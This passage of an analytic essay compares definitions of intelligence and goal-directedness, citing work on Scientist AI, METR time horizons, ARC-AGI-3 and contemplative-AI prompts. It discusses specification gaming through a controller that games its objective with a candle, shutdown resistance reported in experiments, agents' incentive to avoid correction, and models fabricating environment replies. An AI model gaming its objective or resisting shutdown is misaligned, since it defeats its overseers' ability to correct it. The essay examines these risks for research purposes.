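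But the paper's own examples show how hard it is to keep the observer out. It puts "classical on/off thermostats" in the lowest class, which has no memory, and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, in the class above, which has memory but fixed rules. There is a case for either. Between its two switching points, McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heat as it was, so what happens at 20° depends on whether the room was recently too cold or too hot. Whether the thermostat itself has a memory depends on whether we count the switch that stays on or off as part of it. (Both classes fall short of agency, so the confusion doesn't change the verdict.)

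Kenton and colleagues' test for agents also depends on the choice of variables. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless bases its definition of "functional" agency on that test. Functional agency concerns what a system does, not what it experiences.

Abel and colleagues seem right that somebody has to choose a frame, but a judgment relative to a frame can still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both.

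Doctor and colleagues accept a similar relativity, and add that the observer must be intelligent enough to notice when a system is solving problems. This relativity makes both accounts somewhat less precise, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Six cases

The table applies each account to six systems. The control column uses a version of the view without a lasting controller, and the last column separates disagreements about words from those that lead to different predictions.

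| Case | Control | Care | Spontaneity | Integration | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely intelligent: it holds one variable steady | Barely: it works to close one gap | No: it acts only when the temperature changes | Barely: a few parts share one signal | Verbal |
| Wildfire | No: it doesn't get around a gap in the trees | No: it doesn't work towards any state | No: it is erratic, but nothing regulates how much it varies | No: it spreads without acting as a whole | None |
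| Chess engine | Very skilled, but only at chess | Narrow: it considers many positions and nothing off the board | Slight: nobody chose its moves, but somebody fixed its goal | Slight when it plays alone | Predictive: how well it plays with a partner |
| Bacterium | Slight: it finds sugar as conditions change | Slight: it responds to the sugar nearby | Slight: it sometimes changes direction unprompted | Slight alone, perhaps more in a colony | Mostly verbal |
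| Skilled dancer | High: she keeps correcting her balance and timing | High, but because of everything else she cares about | High: the next step takes shape as she moves | High: she and her partner adjust to each other | Predictive: what she does after a slip |
| Ant colony | Moderate: it finds another route if someone blocks a trail | Moderate: its concerns cover the whole nest | Some: scouts wander without a set destination | High: it acts as a whole with no ant in charge | Predictive: what changes if the ants can't signal |

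The argument over the thermostat is about words, because everyone expects the same thing to happen when someone opens a window. The control and care accounts also predict the same behavior from the bacterium near sugar, which is described as reaching a goal in the first account and relieving stress in the second.

The accounts can give different advice about which chess engine to use. Doctor and colleagues point out that people and engines often play together on the same side. Suppose one engine usually beats another, but a human player gets better results with the second as a partner. Someone who equates intelligence with solo success will recommend the first engine, while someone who values integration will recommend the second. A defender of the control view can add partnered games to the list of environments, but then has to admit that solo results were a poor guide to partnered ones.

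The dancer is the best case for spontaneity. If she is performing a fixed sequence, she should return to it as soon as she can after a slip, but if she is improvising, she may turn the slip into the start of something new.

A defender of the control view could say that the dancer's goal was always to dance well, and that either response might achieve it. We could test whether she had that standard in advance by asking a judge to list, before the performance, the responses that would count as dancing well. If the judge can do this and the dancer agrees with the list, the standard existed in advance. If they can agree only afterwards, the standard may have formed during the dance, or it may have existed already, since people can often recognise things they can't describe.

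Even then, the dancer might have a goal in Amir and colleagues' sense, because their goals can include preferences for a whole pattern of experience, not just an end state. They suggest that basketball players enjoy how their movements fit with their teammates', and a dancer may enjoy something similar.

An experimenter could test whether an ant colony has a goal of its own by blocking the chemical trails that ants use as signals. If each ant pursues its own goals and the colony's order is a by-product, the colony should still settle into the same arrangement, only more slowly. If the signals help give the colony such a goal, as gap junctions seem to do for flatworms, it might settle into a different arrangement. For example, after losing half its foragers, the colony might replace only some of them and then stop.

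## Whether intelligence needs goals or stakes of its own

An ant colony has something to achieve and something to lose, since it will starve if its foragers find nothing. A language model, which is first trained to predict how pieces of text continue, may have neither. If such a predictor is intelligent, then defining intelligence as the control of causal processes leaves out an important case, and so does requiring that things can go well or badly for the system itself. Doctor and colleagues make a weaker claim than that requirement. They compare stress to the error that a program reduces in training, so for them even a language model has some stress to relieve.

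### An adviser that wants nothing

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a drive towards some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be highly intelligent with no affordances. But that person still has goals, so a different example is needed to separate intelligence from goals.

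Their test for a goal is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Suppose a program estimates whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the evidence makes a cat 40% likely. A program trained only to match the evidence answers 40%. If its designers count cats twice as heavily in training, its best answer rises to about 57%, which reflects a preference as well as a belief. By this standard, a language model trained only on the patterns in human text isn't goal-directed.

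Bengio and colleagues want to build a more useful system of this kind, which they call *Scientist AI*. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and has a short description. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives more weight to environments with short descriptions. If a theory with three quarters of the weight puts the chance of rain at 20%, and one with the remaining quarter puts it at 60%, the machine answers 30%.

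Scientist AI also has to distinguish what people say from what is true. The sentence "this drug is safe" shows only that somebody wrote it, perhaps to sell the drug. A language model that imitates people may repeat the claim. Scientist AI would treat the drug's safety as a possible cause of the sentence, alongside the writer's motives, and estimate how likely the drug is to be safe.

Such a system could help plan research. Suppose it gives equal weight to two theories about a plant disease. An experiment in which both theories predict that the plant will die would not help it choose between them. Another experiment, in which one theory predicts death and the other recovery, would supply one bit of information. Scientist AI would suggest the second experiment, and people would carry it out.

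If this worked, it would be hard to deny that the system was intelligent, because it would explain things, predict them and find good questions, even though it left every decision to somebody else. Richens and Everitt's theorems also allow for an adviser of this kind.

### Whether accuracy is a goal

A predictor arguably does have a goal, which is to predict correctly. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe learning as an optimisation problem. Training shapes the system's behaviour to keep error low, which is enough for a goal in the broad sense that covers thermostats. Legg and Hutter's formula can also reward a system for correct guesses, so a good predictor gets part of its score that way.

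This reply works for the definition of intelligence as success in reaching goals. It works less well for the definition in terms of control, because a system can forecast rain correctly without having any control over whether it rains.

The difference between the two kinds of goal matters when a prediction can make itself true. Suppose a bank's customers trust a forecaster so much that the bank will fail if she predicts failure and survive if she predicts survival. Either prediction would be accurate, so wanting this prediction to be right gives her no reason to prefer one. If she owns shares in the bank, she has a reason to predict survival. She also has a reason to choose if she wants to be right as often as possible over the next ten years, because one outcome may leave the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues give this as a way a machine that only answers questions could come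 to steer events.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent it through how they train the predictor. The data stay fixed during a training run, and nobody selects a version of the system because of what happened after it released a prediction. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. It can still work out how each forecast would affect the bank. If several forecasts would come true, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

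That arrangement moves the goal to a larger system. The predictor, the code and the people who wrote the rules together favor some outcomes over others, much as a thermostat and its designers together can adapt in ways the thermostat alone can't. But most of the knowledge is still in the predictor, which supports the claim that a system can have knowledge without having a goal.

A predictor might also acquire a goal by accident. The 2026 paper sets an upper limit on this risk by multiplying two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it at most a hundredfold, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the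 real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. They accept that a hidden optimiser inside the network remains possible.

Their 2025 proposal assumes that a goal has to be stored somewhere, so it relies partly on the system having no memory between questions. The photograph program casts doubt on this reasoning. It can favour cats every time without remembering any earlier photograph, because its fixed settings store the preference. Having no memory between questions would make it harder for a system to carry out a long plan, but wouldn't remove a bias stored in its settings.

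### Predictors that learn to act

Developers give most chatbots further training, teaching them to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues say this training typically makes chatbots goal-directed.

Even without that training, a predictor can behave like an agent. Someone writes a goal into the model's prompt, and the model predicts what a person with that goal would do next. A surrounding program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The same loop would turn Scientist AI into an agent, a misuse its designers worry about.

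The loop gives the model an aim and the means to act, but it needn't add any knowledge of the task. This is some evidence that the intelligence was there before the goal. A defender of the control view can answer that the model learned from people who had goals, so its skill came from controllers. That may well be how it acquired the skill, but a definition of intelligence has to classify what a system can do now, and a person who learned chess from ambitious players doesn't need their ambition to understand a position.

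A more practical objection is that a passive system would lose out to active ones, which can run searches, test code and collect new information. According to the 2026 paper, however, the complete system can do these things while the predictor stays disinterested. For example, a component that chooses which database to search should count a search as successful if it improves the prediction.

This partly supports the control view, because searching is an action, and a component that keeps choosing searches until the error falls is using feedback to reduce a quantity. It controls its own uncertainty, even if it has no preference about the bank. A predictor that only answers is therefore a good counterexample to the causal wording, and a more convincing one than a predictor that also searches for the information it needs.

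### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers can partly settle whether a system has a goal by measuring how much assuming that goal helps them predict the system's behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to base a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. They model the mouse as behaving as randomly as it can while still getting the cheese that often. They then compare how well this model and a coin toss predict its moves:

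0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, against ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always moved away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its moves would be just as predictable from the cheese's position.

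The measure helps with the dispute about accuracy. Suppose a forecaster sees a dark sky or a clear one, equally often, and dark skies always bring rain. If she forecasts correctly 80% of the time, she scores 0.19 for the goal of being right, exactly as the mouse does for the cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so for the goal of making it rain she scores nothing. Both sides are therefore right about something. A predictor can be highly goal-directed towards accuracy and not at all towards the events it predicts. (MacDermott is also one of the authors of the Scientist AI proposal.)

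The scores also show that goal-directedness is a poor measure of intelligence, because they add up over decisions. A thermostat that chose the better of two options 60 times would score 60 × 0.69, or about 42, while a brilliant person who did so once would score 0.69.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also objects to looking for goals inside a system, because researchers must decide what counts as finding one. The criticism is partly right, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires someone to choose the variables and either a goal or a set of possible goals. But two people who agree on those choices will get the same score, as with Abel and colleagues' frames.

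### Using the abilities one has

A weak system may fail at a task while trying as hard as it can, and a strong one may fail because it stops early. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

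Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower 15 cm high on average. A model that can build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one scores 2/3 for goal-directedness. A model with worse judgement that can build only a 16 cm tower, and does, scores 1, so it is less capable but fully goal-directed.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. The models gave written commands to measure and stack three to five simulated blocks.

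| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing one |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to some actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
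| Combined | Plan and build the towers without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

The measurements were noisy. A single measurement of a block 8 cm high was typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements would be off by only 0.2 cm. A model therefore had to decide whether another measurement was worth taking.

Most models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Models often took too few measurements, even though they had estimated heights well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and came close enough to full goal-directedness that Everitt and colleagues couldn't be certain they fell short. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. A model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its score for task performance alone.

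These results are good evidence that capability and goal-directedness are different, but they don't necessarily show that the models fell short through lack of effort. A model might measure blocks well when that is the whole task but lose track of the readings in a longer one, and the separate tests wouldn't detect that missing ability. The models are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

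*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the confusion of goal-directedness with ability by looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. The researchers first test the agent's basic skills, then change the environment to see whether it still pursues its goal. They also use probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. If the probes show that the agent has the blocks' positions wrong, a move that looks foolish may be a sensible step towards its goal. The failure is harder to blame on ignorance if the agent has the positions right and a plan that fits them, but does something else.

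### Something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". On his view, we should expect a model to stop measuring after two readings, because it has no stake in whether its answer is right. Another philosopher, Brian Cantwell Smith, distinguishes reckoning, which computers do, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world and to getting it right. A pharmacist reckons when she checks a dose against a table, but uses judgement when she realises that the table can't be meant for the small child in front of her and rings the doctor.

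Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on theories of life and mind, argues that stakes could come from living systems being *precarious*: they fall apart unless their own activity keeps them going. A thermostat can be switched off for months and still be a thermostat, but a bacterium soon dies if it stops repairing itself. The bacterium therefore has a reason to prefer sugar, and that reason doesn't depend on an observer or designer. This is a good answer to where a first goal comes from, since a system that didn't act to keep itself going wouldn't last long enough to have other goals.

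The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio would like to give robots vulnerable bodies whose condition the robots have to regulate. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger regulates its battery, but it doesn't fall apart if the battery runs out. A robot made of soft material that tore easily would have more to protect, and could use the state of its body to judge whether events were good or bad.

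Living things also lose energy when they make mistakes. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes a tick that waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. It then lets go and, if its prediction is right, lands on an animal. If it misses, it uses a good deal of energy climbing back up. A language model also uses energy to produce a wrong answer, but its operator supplies the electricity.

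The tick also shows that stakes aren't enough for intelligence, since its life is at stake and it isn't very intelligent. So the strong care view has to claim that stakes are *necessary*, and language models are a test case for that claim.

If a drug made a surgeon immune to hunger, pain and death, she would have much less to lose, but she could presumably operate as well the next morning as the day before. After a few years, she might get careless or stop coming to work. This suggests that stakes help people develop and keep using their abilities, but that the abilities can remain after the stakes are gone. Sahil's example of people who can't feel pain similarly separates intelligence from self-protection.

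A supporter of the strong view can fairly reply that the surgeon still cares about her patients. To remove that care too, we would have to imagine a surgeon who operated perfectly and felt nothing about the result. People would have good reason to distrust her, but it's less clear that they would call her unintelligent.

### What present systems can do

The 2026 results of systems without stakes make it hard to argue that they do badly at long or unfamiliar tasks without step-by-step instructions, as we might expect if intelligence required stakes.

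METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, but METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

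A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for 16 hours or can replace a person for two days. But to finish such a task at all, a system usually has to detect and correct its mistakes, so finishing is good evidence of control. It also suggests that newer systems don't give up as readily as the ones that measured too few blocks, though METR didn't measure effort separately from ability.

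A model's time horizon gives little evidence of whether the model cares about succeeding. Somebody else chose each task and decided what would count as success. The model would get the same score whether it finished because success mattered to it, because training had rewarded finishing, or because it predicted what a diligent programmer would do.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a system needs someone to give it a goal. In its interactive environments, the agent has to work out the goal through its own actions. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when it was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July.

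In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day in September. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it is the same for every company's model. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model.

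Both scores are far above any system's score in March, and they show control in an unfamiliar setting, including the ability to discover a goal. The gap between them shows that we can't attribute this ability to the model alone. Comparisons between models should use the lower score, but there is reason to use the higher one when asking what a whole system can do, just as we would judge an accountant by her work with her notebook and not only by what she can remember.

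Neither score shows that the agent formed a goal of its own, because the designers of each environment had already decided what counted as winning and the agent had to work out what that was. A child who turns a cardboard box into a bus, by contrast, chooses the goal. The test also doesn't show whether the agent had any interest in winning apart from its instructions and training.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites experiments in which models resisted being shut down while a task was unfinished. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, so this resistance doesn't by itself show that the system has something to lose. If the resistance stops once the task is done, the system was protecting the task, since a precarious creature would still have a reason to protect itself. The models might also be imitating people, who write a great deal about not wanting to die.

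Smith could accept all these results and call them very impressive reckoning. But he could say that of any success unless he specifies what a system without stakes will get wrong. One candidate is the pharmacist's case. Researchers could give people and models a series of routine tasks, a few of which would harm somebody if done as written, and count how often each stops to ask. If models did as well as careful pharmacists, that would be evidence that judgement doesn't need stakes. The strong care view would be much more plausible if models kept doing the harmful tasks without asking.

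### Learning in place of control

Other researchers avoid some of these disputes by defining intelligence in terms of learning. Chollet defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one learned from 50 games and the other from 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but the two are equal by a definition based only on how well they control the game now.

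Chollet designed the original ARC test with this in mind. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Poth and colleagues describe one in which the solver must count the dots inside several frames and copy the frame with the most. They report that the second version of the test limits computing power, because an expensive system from OpenAI had nearly closed the gap between machines and people on the first. Without such a limit, a system may score well by trying a huge number of possibilities.

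The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3. A high score shows that a system can learn a new environment, but to judge how efficiently it learns, we'd also need to know how much it had practiced on similar ones. Chollet's definition still involves goals, because skill is always skill at some task, and each task needs a standard of success. But it makes no claim about whose goals these are or whether the learner minds failing.

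Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system with unlimited time could check every possibility, so its success would be little evidence of how well it thinks. An intelligent system has limited time, so it has to choose what to think about.

Scientist AI might meet this condition with no goal beyond accuracy. Bengio and colleagues expect it to prefer different theories at different scales because its computing power is limited. The equations of quantum physics apply to a large molecule, but solving them would take far too long, so the system would use the rougher rules of chemistry, and biology for a whole organism. Choosing a theory that is good enough for the time available is the kind of adaptation Wang means. Having limited resources requires the system to set priorities, but it doesn't follow that the system has stakes of its own.

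Poth and colleagues give prediction a larger role, but they still define intelligent behaviour as *adaptive control* that comes from accurate prediction. Accuracy has two parts, which they compare to shooting at a target. *Trueness* is how close the shots are to the bullseye on average, and *precision* is how close they are to one another. A forecaster who always predicts a temperature between −40° and 50° is never wrong, but the forecasts are too imprecise to help anyone decide what to wear.

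They also think an intelligent system must be able to fit an abstract idea to a new situation, which they call *re-concretisation*. New Caledonian crows, for example, can bend wire into a hook to reach food, although wire isn't found in forests. By contrast, a network trained to tell whether a photograph contained an animal had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which are common in photographs of animals, and it made mistakes when the background was sharp.

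Poth and colleagues conclude that artificial systems are at a disadvantage because they lack bodies, learn from a fixed set of examples and do nothing once they have given an answer. The last point no longer describes the best agents well, since they act, observe the result and act again. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also count against the claim that such systems struggle to apply what they know in new settings, at least on a screen. The claim may still hold for physical skills. Poth and colleagues point out that a ballet dancer can learn salsa quickly because she already has a feel for balance and timing, while a language model can only describe the steps.

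The dancer in that example could have picked up salsa quickly because she has a body to learn with or because she can injure it. A robot that was cheap to repair and had no need to protect itself would separate these explanations. If it learned ballet and then picked up salsa as fast as she did, the speed would come from having a body rather than from having something at stake.

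## What each definition tells a designer to build

Whoever built that robot would also have to decide what it should try to do, and the answer would differ across the four accounts. An account can be a good guide to design even if it is a poor definition of intelligence. A designer who followed the control view would write down an objective and give the robot the causal knowledge and planning ability to reach it. One who favoured care would connect the robot to people's needs, one who favoured spontaneity would leave its aims open, and one who favoured integration would build it to work as part of somebody's life.

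### A stated objective

Most AI developers already state an objective. Doctor and colleagues note that every AI technique has a mathematically well-defined goal, even when it isn't obvious. A program that recognises cats learns from pictures that people have labelled. A program that sorts data into clusters has no labels, but it still minimises a number, such as the distance between points in the same cluster. In evolutionary computing, the programmer writes a "fitness function" that determines which candidates survive. The rest of the design is a causal model, which theorems by Richens and his colleagues show a system needs if it has to cope with many changes.

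Problems start when the objective is slightly wrong. Suppose a designer who wants a warm room gives a heating controller 10 points if the thermometer reads 20° and subtracts one point for each unit of fuel.

| What the controller can do | Its best plan | Fuel used | Score | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the furnace | Heat the room | 6 | 4 | 20° |
| Also close the shutters | Close them, then heat the room | 2 | 8 | 20° |
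| Also pick things up | Hold a candle under the thermometer | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5° |

Each controller scores higher than the one before, but the third leaves the room freezing. The second was a real improvement on the first, so the designer had good reason to trust her objective. The third has the best causal model because it captures the fact that the reading depends only on the air next to the thermometer.

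A more skilful system chooses from a longer list of plans. The best plan on a longer list can't score lower, but it can be much worse in ways the objective doesn't measure. The dangerous mistakes are those where the objective leaves out something the system can sacrifice for a higher score. Some other mistakes don't get worse with skill. If the designer had typed 21° by accident, a better controller would just give her 21° more reliably.

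She could ban candles, but the controller might then put the thermometer in a bowl of warm water. A better design would have the controller treat the score as evidence of what she wants and ask her when a plan looks strange. That requires it to learn her goal while it runs, so the goal is no longer completely predefined.

A designer who isn't sure of the goal can also have the system keep its options open. Suppose a robot will get one of ten errands tomorrow, all equally likely. If it charges its battery tonight, it could do any of nine of them, and otherwise only four. It should charge tonight, before it knows which errand it will get. Energy, money and working parts are useful for most goals in the same way.

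This is just as true of a bad goal. A robot with the candle-holder's objective has reason to charge its battery and to avoid being switched off before anyone corrects it.

### Keeping someone else's options open

One response is to build a machine that protects a person's options instead of its own. The designer trains an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information her actions can transmit to what she later senses.

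Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair is in a flat with four rooms and can't open the doors. She can reach only the room she is in, so she has 0 bits of choice about which room to be in. If an assistant opens the doors, she can reach all four rooms, which gives her 2 bits. The assistant doesn't need to know where she wants to go to do this. An assistant that guessed she wanted the kitchen and wheeled her there would save her some effort when it was right. But if she wants the kitchen only 70% of the time, it would take her to the wrong room on three trips out of ten.

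A designer could use the same idea to decide when a coding assistant should stop. If the next line of a program is 98% certain, the programmer's choice of it carries only about 0.14 bits, so the assistant can type it for her. If two continuations are equally likely, her choice carries a full bit, and the assistant should leave it to her. An assistant trained only to finish programs would have no reason to stop there.

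This is still a stated objective, and it can be the wrong one. A television with 1,000 channels offers about 10 bits, while a telephone that can only call the woman's daughter adds one. She would probably rather have the telephone. The assistant might also increase her options by reducing someone else's, for example by giving her sole use of a thermostat she shares with her husband.

People sometimes want fewer options, too. A grandmother who promises to look after her grandson every Friday gives up most other things she could do on Fridays, and she may be glad to. An assistant that valued only the number of options she had would advise against the promise.

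These mistakes seem less dangerous than the candle, because a person with plenty of options can usually correct a machine that annoys her, but only if she can still switch it off. An off switch counts for far fewer bits than a television, so the designer should make it a fixed requirement and not leave it to the calculation.

### Sensors that face outwards

Doctor and colleagues would take some of the sensors a robot uses to regulate itself and point them at other beings, like a thermostat with a second sensor in the flat next door.

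Doctor and colleagues describe a transfer of stress, in which one system signals its stress to a second, which then acts to reduce it. Something like this already happens when a person gives an AI system instructions, and more and more AI systems send back signals that prompt the person to change how she uses them. The two systems need a protocol so that the signal leads to the right help. Doctor and colleagues think such protocols could be the foundation for artificial "Bodhisattva agents".

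They don't give a formula, but a simple one shows what the designer has to choose:

robot's total stress = its own stress + w × the other being's stress

Suppose the robot is 3 units short of charge and a man nearby has 5 units of thirst. If w is 1, the robot brings him water first. If w is 0.5, his thirst counts as only 2.5 units, so the robot goes to its charger first.

The Bodhisattva's vow seems to require a weight w of 1 for everybody, which creates a difficulty for anyone building a household robot. If 1,000 people in the town have 5 units of stress each, the robot's owner accounts for only 0.1% of the total, and the robot might reasonably leave him to help somebody in greater need. He probably wouldn't want a machine that works like this, though a hospital might.

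A designer can also choose the shape of the robot's concern, as well as its size. Doctor and colleagues sketch care light cones of different shapes, including those of a "futurist", who cares mainly about certain complex future scenarios, and a "historian", who cares mainly about the past. A futurist robot might refuse a dying man his whisky to protect his liver ten years from now.

Care doesn't avoid the problem of the candle either. The robot can't sense stress directly, only signs of it. If it measures stress by the sound of crying, it can lower the reading by closing the nursery door while the baby is still stressed. A better sensor would help, but a more skilful robot would also find subtler ways to remove the signs without relieving the stress.

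Doctor and colleagues also point out that playing strength in chess isn't always transitive. Player A can regularly beat B, and B can regularly beat C, without A regularly beating C. They cite Mikhail Tal, who won two games and lost nine against Boris Spassky between 1954 and 1965, although Tal became world champion in those years. After 1965 he won five and lost none. This record suggests that a player's results depend on the opponent as well as on general strength, though it can't show a cycle, which takes at least three players. A designer might therefore do better to combine different players than to look for the single best one. Doctor and colleagues think the partners in mixed teams of people and engines may extend one another's care and so play better together.

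Doctor and colleagues present the Bodhisattva vow as a design principle for both people and machines. They recommend creating only beings with a large, outward-facing capacity for compassion, and suggest that artificial general intelligence would require a radical expansion of goals around care. That claim now looks too strong, since the systems that did well on ARC-AGI-3 were not built around the vow. They call building an agent that could take the vow a "profound challenge" and report no attempt to do so.

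### Asking a model to care

The closest thing to a trial is a set of experiments from 2025 on "contemplative AI". The researchers worked with four Buddhist principles: *emptiness*, which they apply by having a model hold its beliefs and goals lightly; *non-duality*, or not drawing a sharp line between self and others; *mindfulness*, or watching one's own reasoning; and *boundless care*. They propose building these into a system's architecture, its written rules or the rewards for its reasoning, but they tested the simpler method of putting them into prompts.

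In the first experiment, GPT-4o answered 100 potentially harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark, with seven kinds of prompt. The boundless-care prompt instructed the model to treat any being's suffering as a sign that the model itself was misaligned, which is roughly the outward-facing sensor put into words. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Average score | Gain over the plain request |
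|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Emptiness, with a separate step to reflect on biases and harms | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness without the separate step. With all four principles together, the average score rose by nearly one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary (effect size d = 0.96). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen answer to the combined prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen plain answer about 75% of the time.

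It's less clear what improved. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance were three of the seven criteria and made up 40% of the total score. Several prompts ask for compassion. If a prompt raised only those three ratings by 30 points each, the total would rise by 12 points, about as much as it did with the boundless-care prompt.

One of the researchers' examples fits this explanation. A student who hasn't studied asks for help with cheating on a test. With the plain request, the model refuses in one line. With the boundless-care prompt, it expresses sympathy, suggests talking to the teacher, and offers to help him use the time he has left. The second answer is better, and the student may well be better off for it, but it isn't safer, because the model didn't help him cheat either time.

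The comparison also doesn't show how much the Buddhist content mattered, because the plain request had no extra text. To find out, the researchers would need to try an equally long secular prompt, perhaps one that told the model to be kind and think about possible harm.

The second experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The model played repeated rounds against opponents that cooperated with different probabilities. The contemplative prompts made it cooperate more, and most of them raised the two players' combined score. The researchers report an effect size above 7.

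That figure is very large, but a large d can come from very consistent behaviour as well as from a large change. If one prompt led to cooperation in 20% of rounds and another in 90%, and games with the same prompt typically varied by 10 percentage points, d would be 7. A model that follows an instruction the same way every time will easily produce values this large.

The combined score can also hide exploitation. In a common version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, a player who switches from never cooperating to always cooperating lowers its own average from 3 points a round to 1.5, but raises the combined average from 3.5 to 5.5. The researchers say that their prompts didn't make the model naive, and that it cooperated more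 cautiously with the emptiness and mindfulness prompts. Checking this would require looking at the model's own score as well.

None of this shows that the model cares in Doctor and colleagues' sense, which requires spending energy on something despite disturbances. A furnace that runs only while someone holds down the switch isn't controlling the temperature. A better test would give a model a long job, reward it for finishing quickly, and have it come across someone in difficulty along the way. Stopping to help when nobody had mentioned compassion would be much better evidence that it cares. It might have learned to do so from training, but that wouldn't rule out caring, since a thermostat's setting also comes from someone else.

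### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed instead in 2025 that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only familiar case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one direct it. People may soon be in the baby's position, so it would help if the machines cared about them.

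The example of the mother and baby does show that greater ability needn't lead to domination. The mother can work out how to ignore the crying, but she doesn't want to. Her attachment to this particular baby also avoids the household robot's problem.

But mothers don't obey their babies. A mother takes the scissors away however loudly the child objects, and an adult might not want a machine to treat him like that. Mothers also prefer their own children to other people's, so two machines that each looked after one family could compete ruthlessly for a place at a good school. Children also grow up, so a machine that cared like a good parent would have to aim to be needed less, whereas the company selling it might prefer the opposite.

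Hinton's proposal also doesn't tell an engineer how to produce the instinct. A human mother's care comes from evolution, her hormones and her own experience of being looked after. It's not obvious which of these a machine could do without.

### Shear's case against steering

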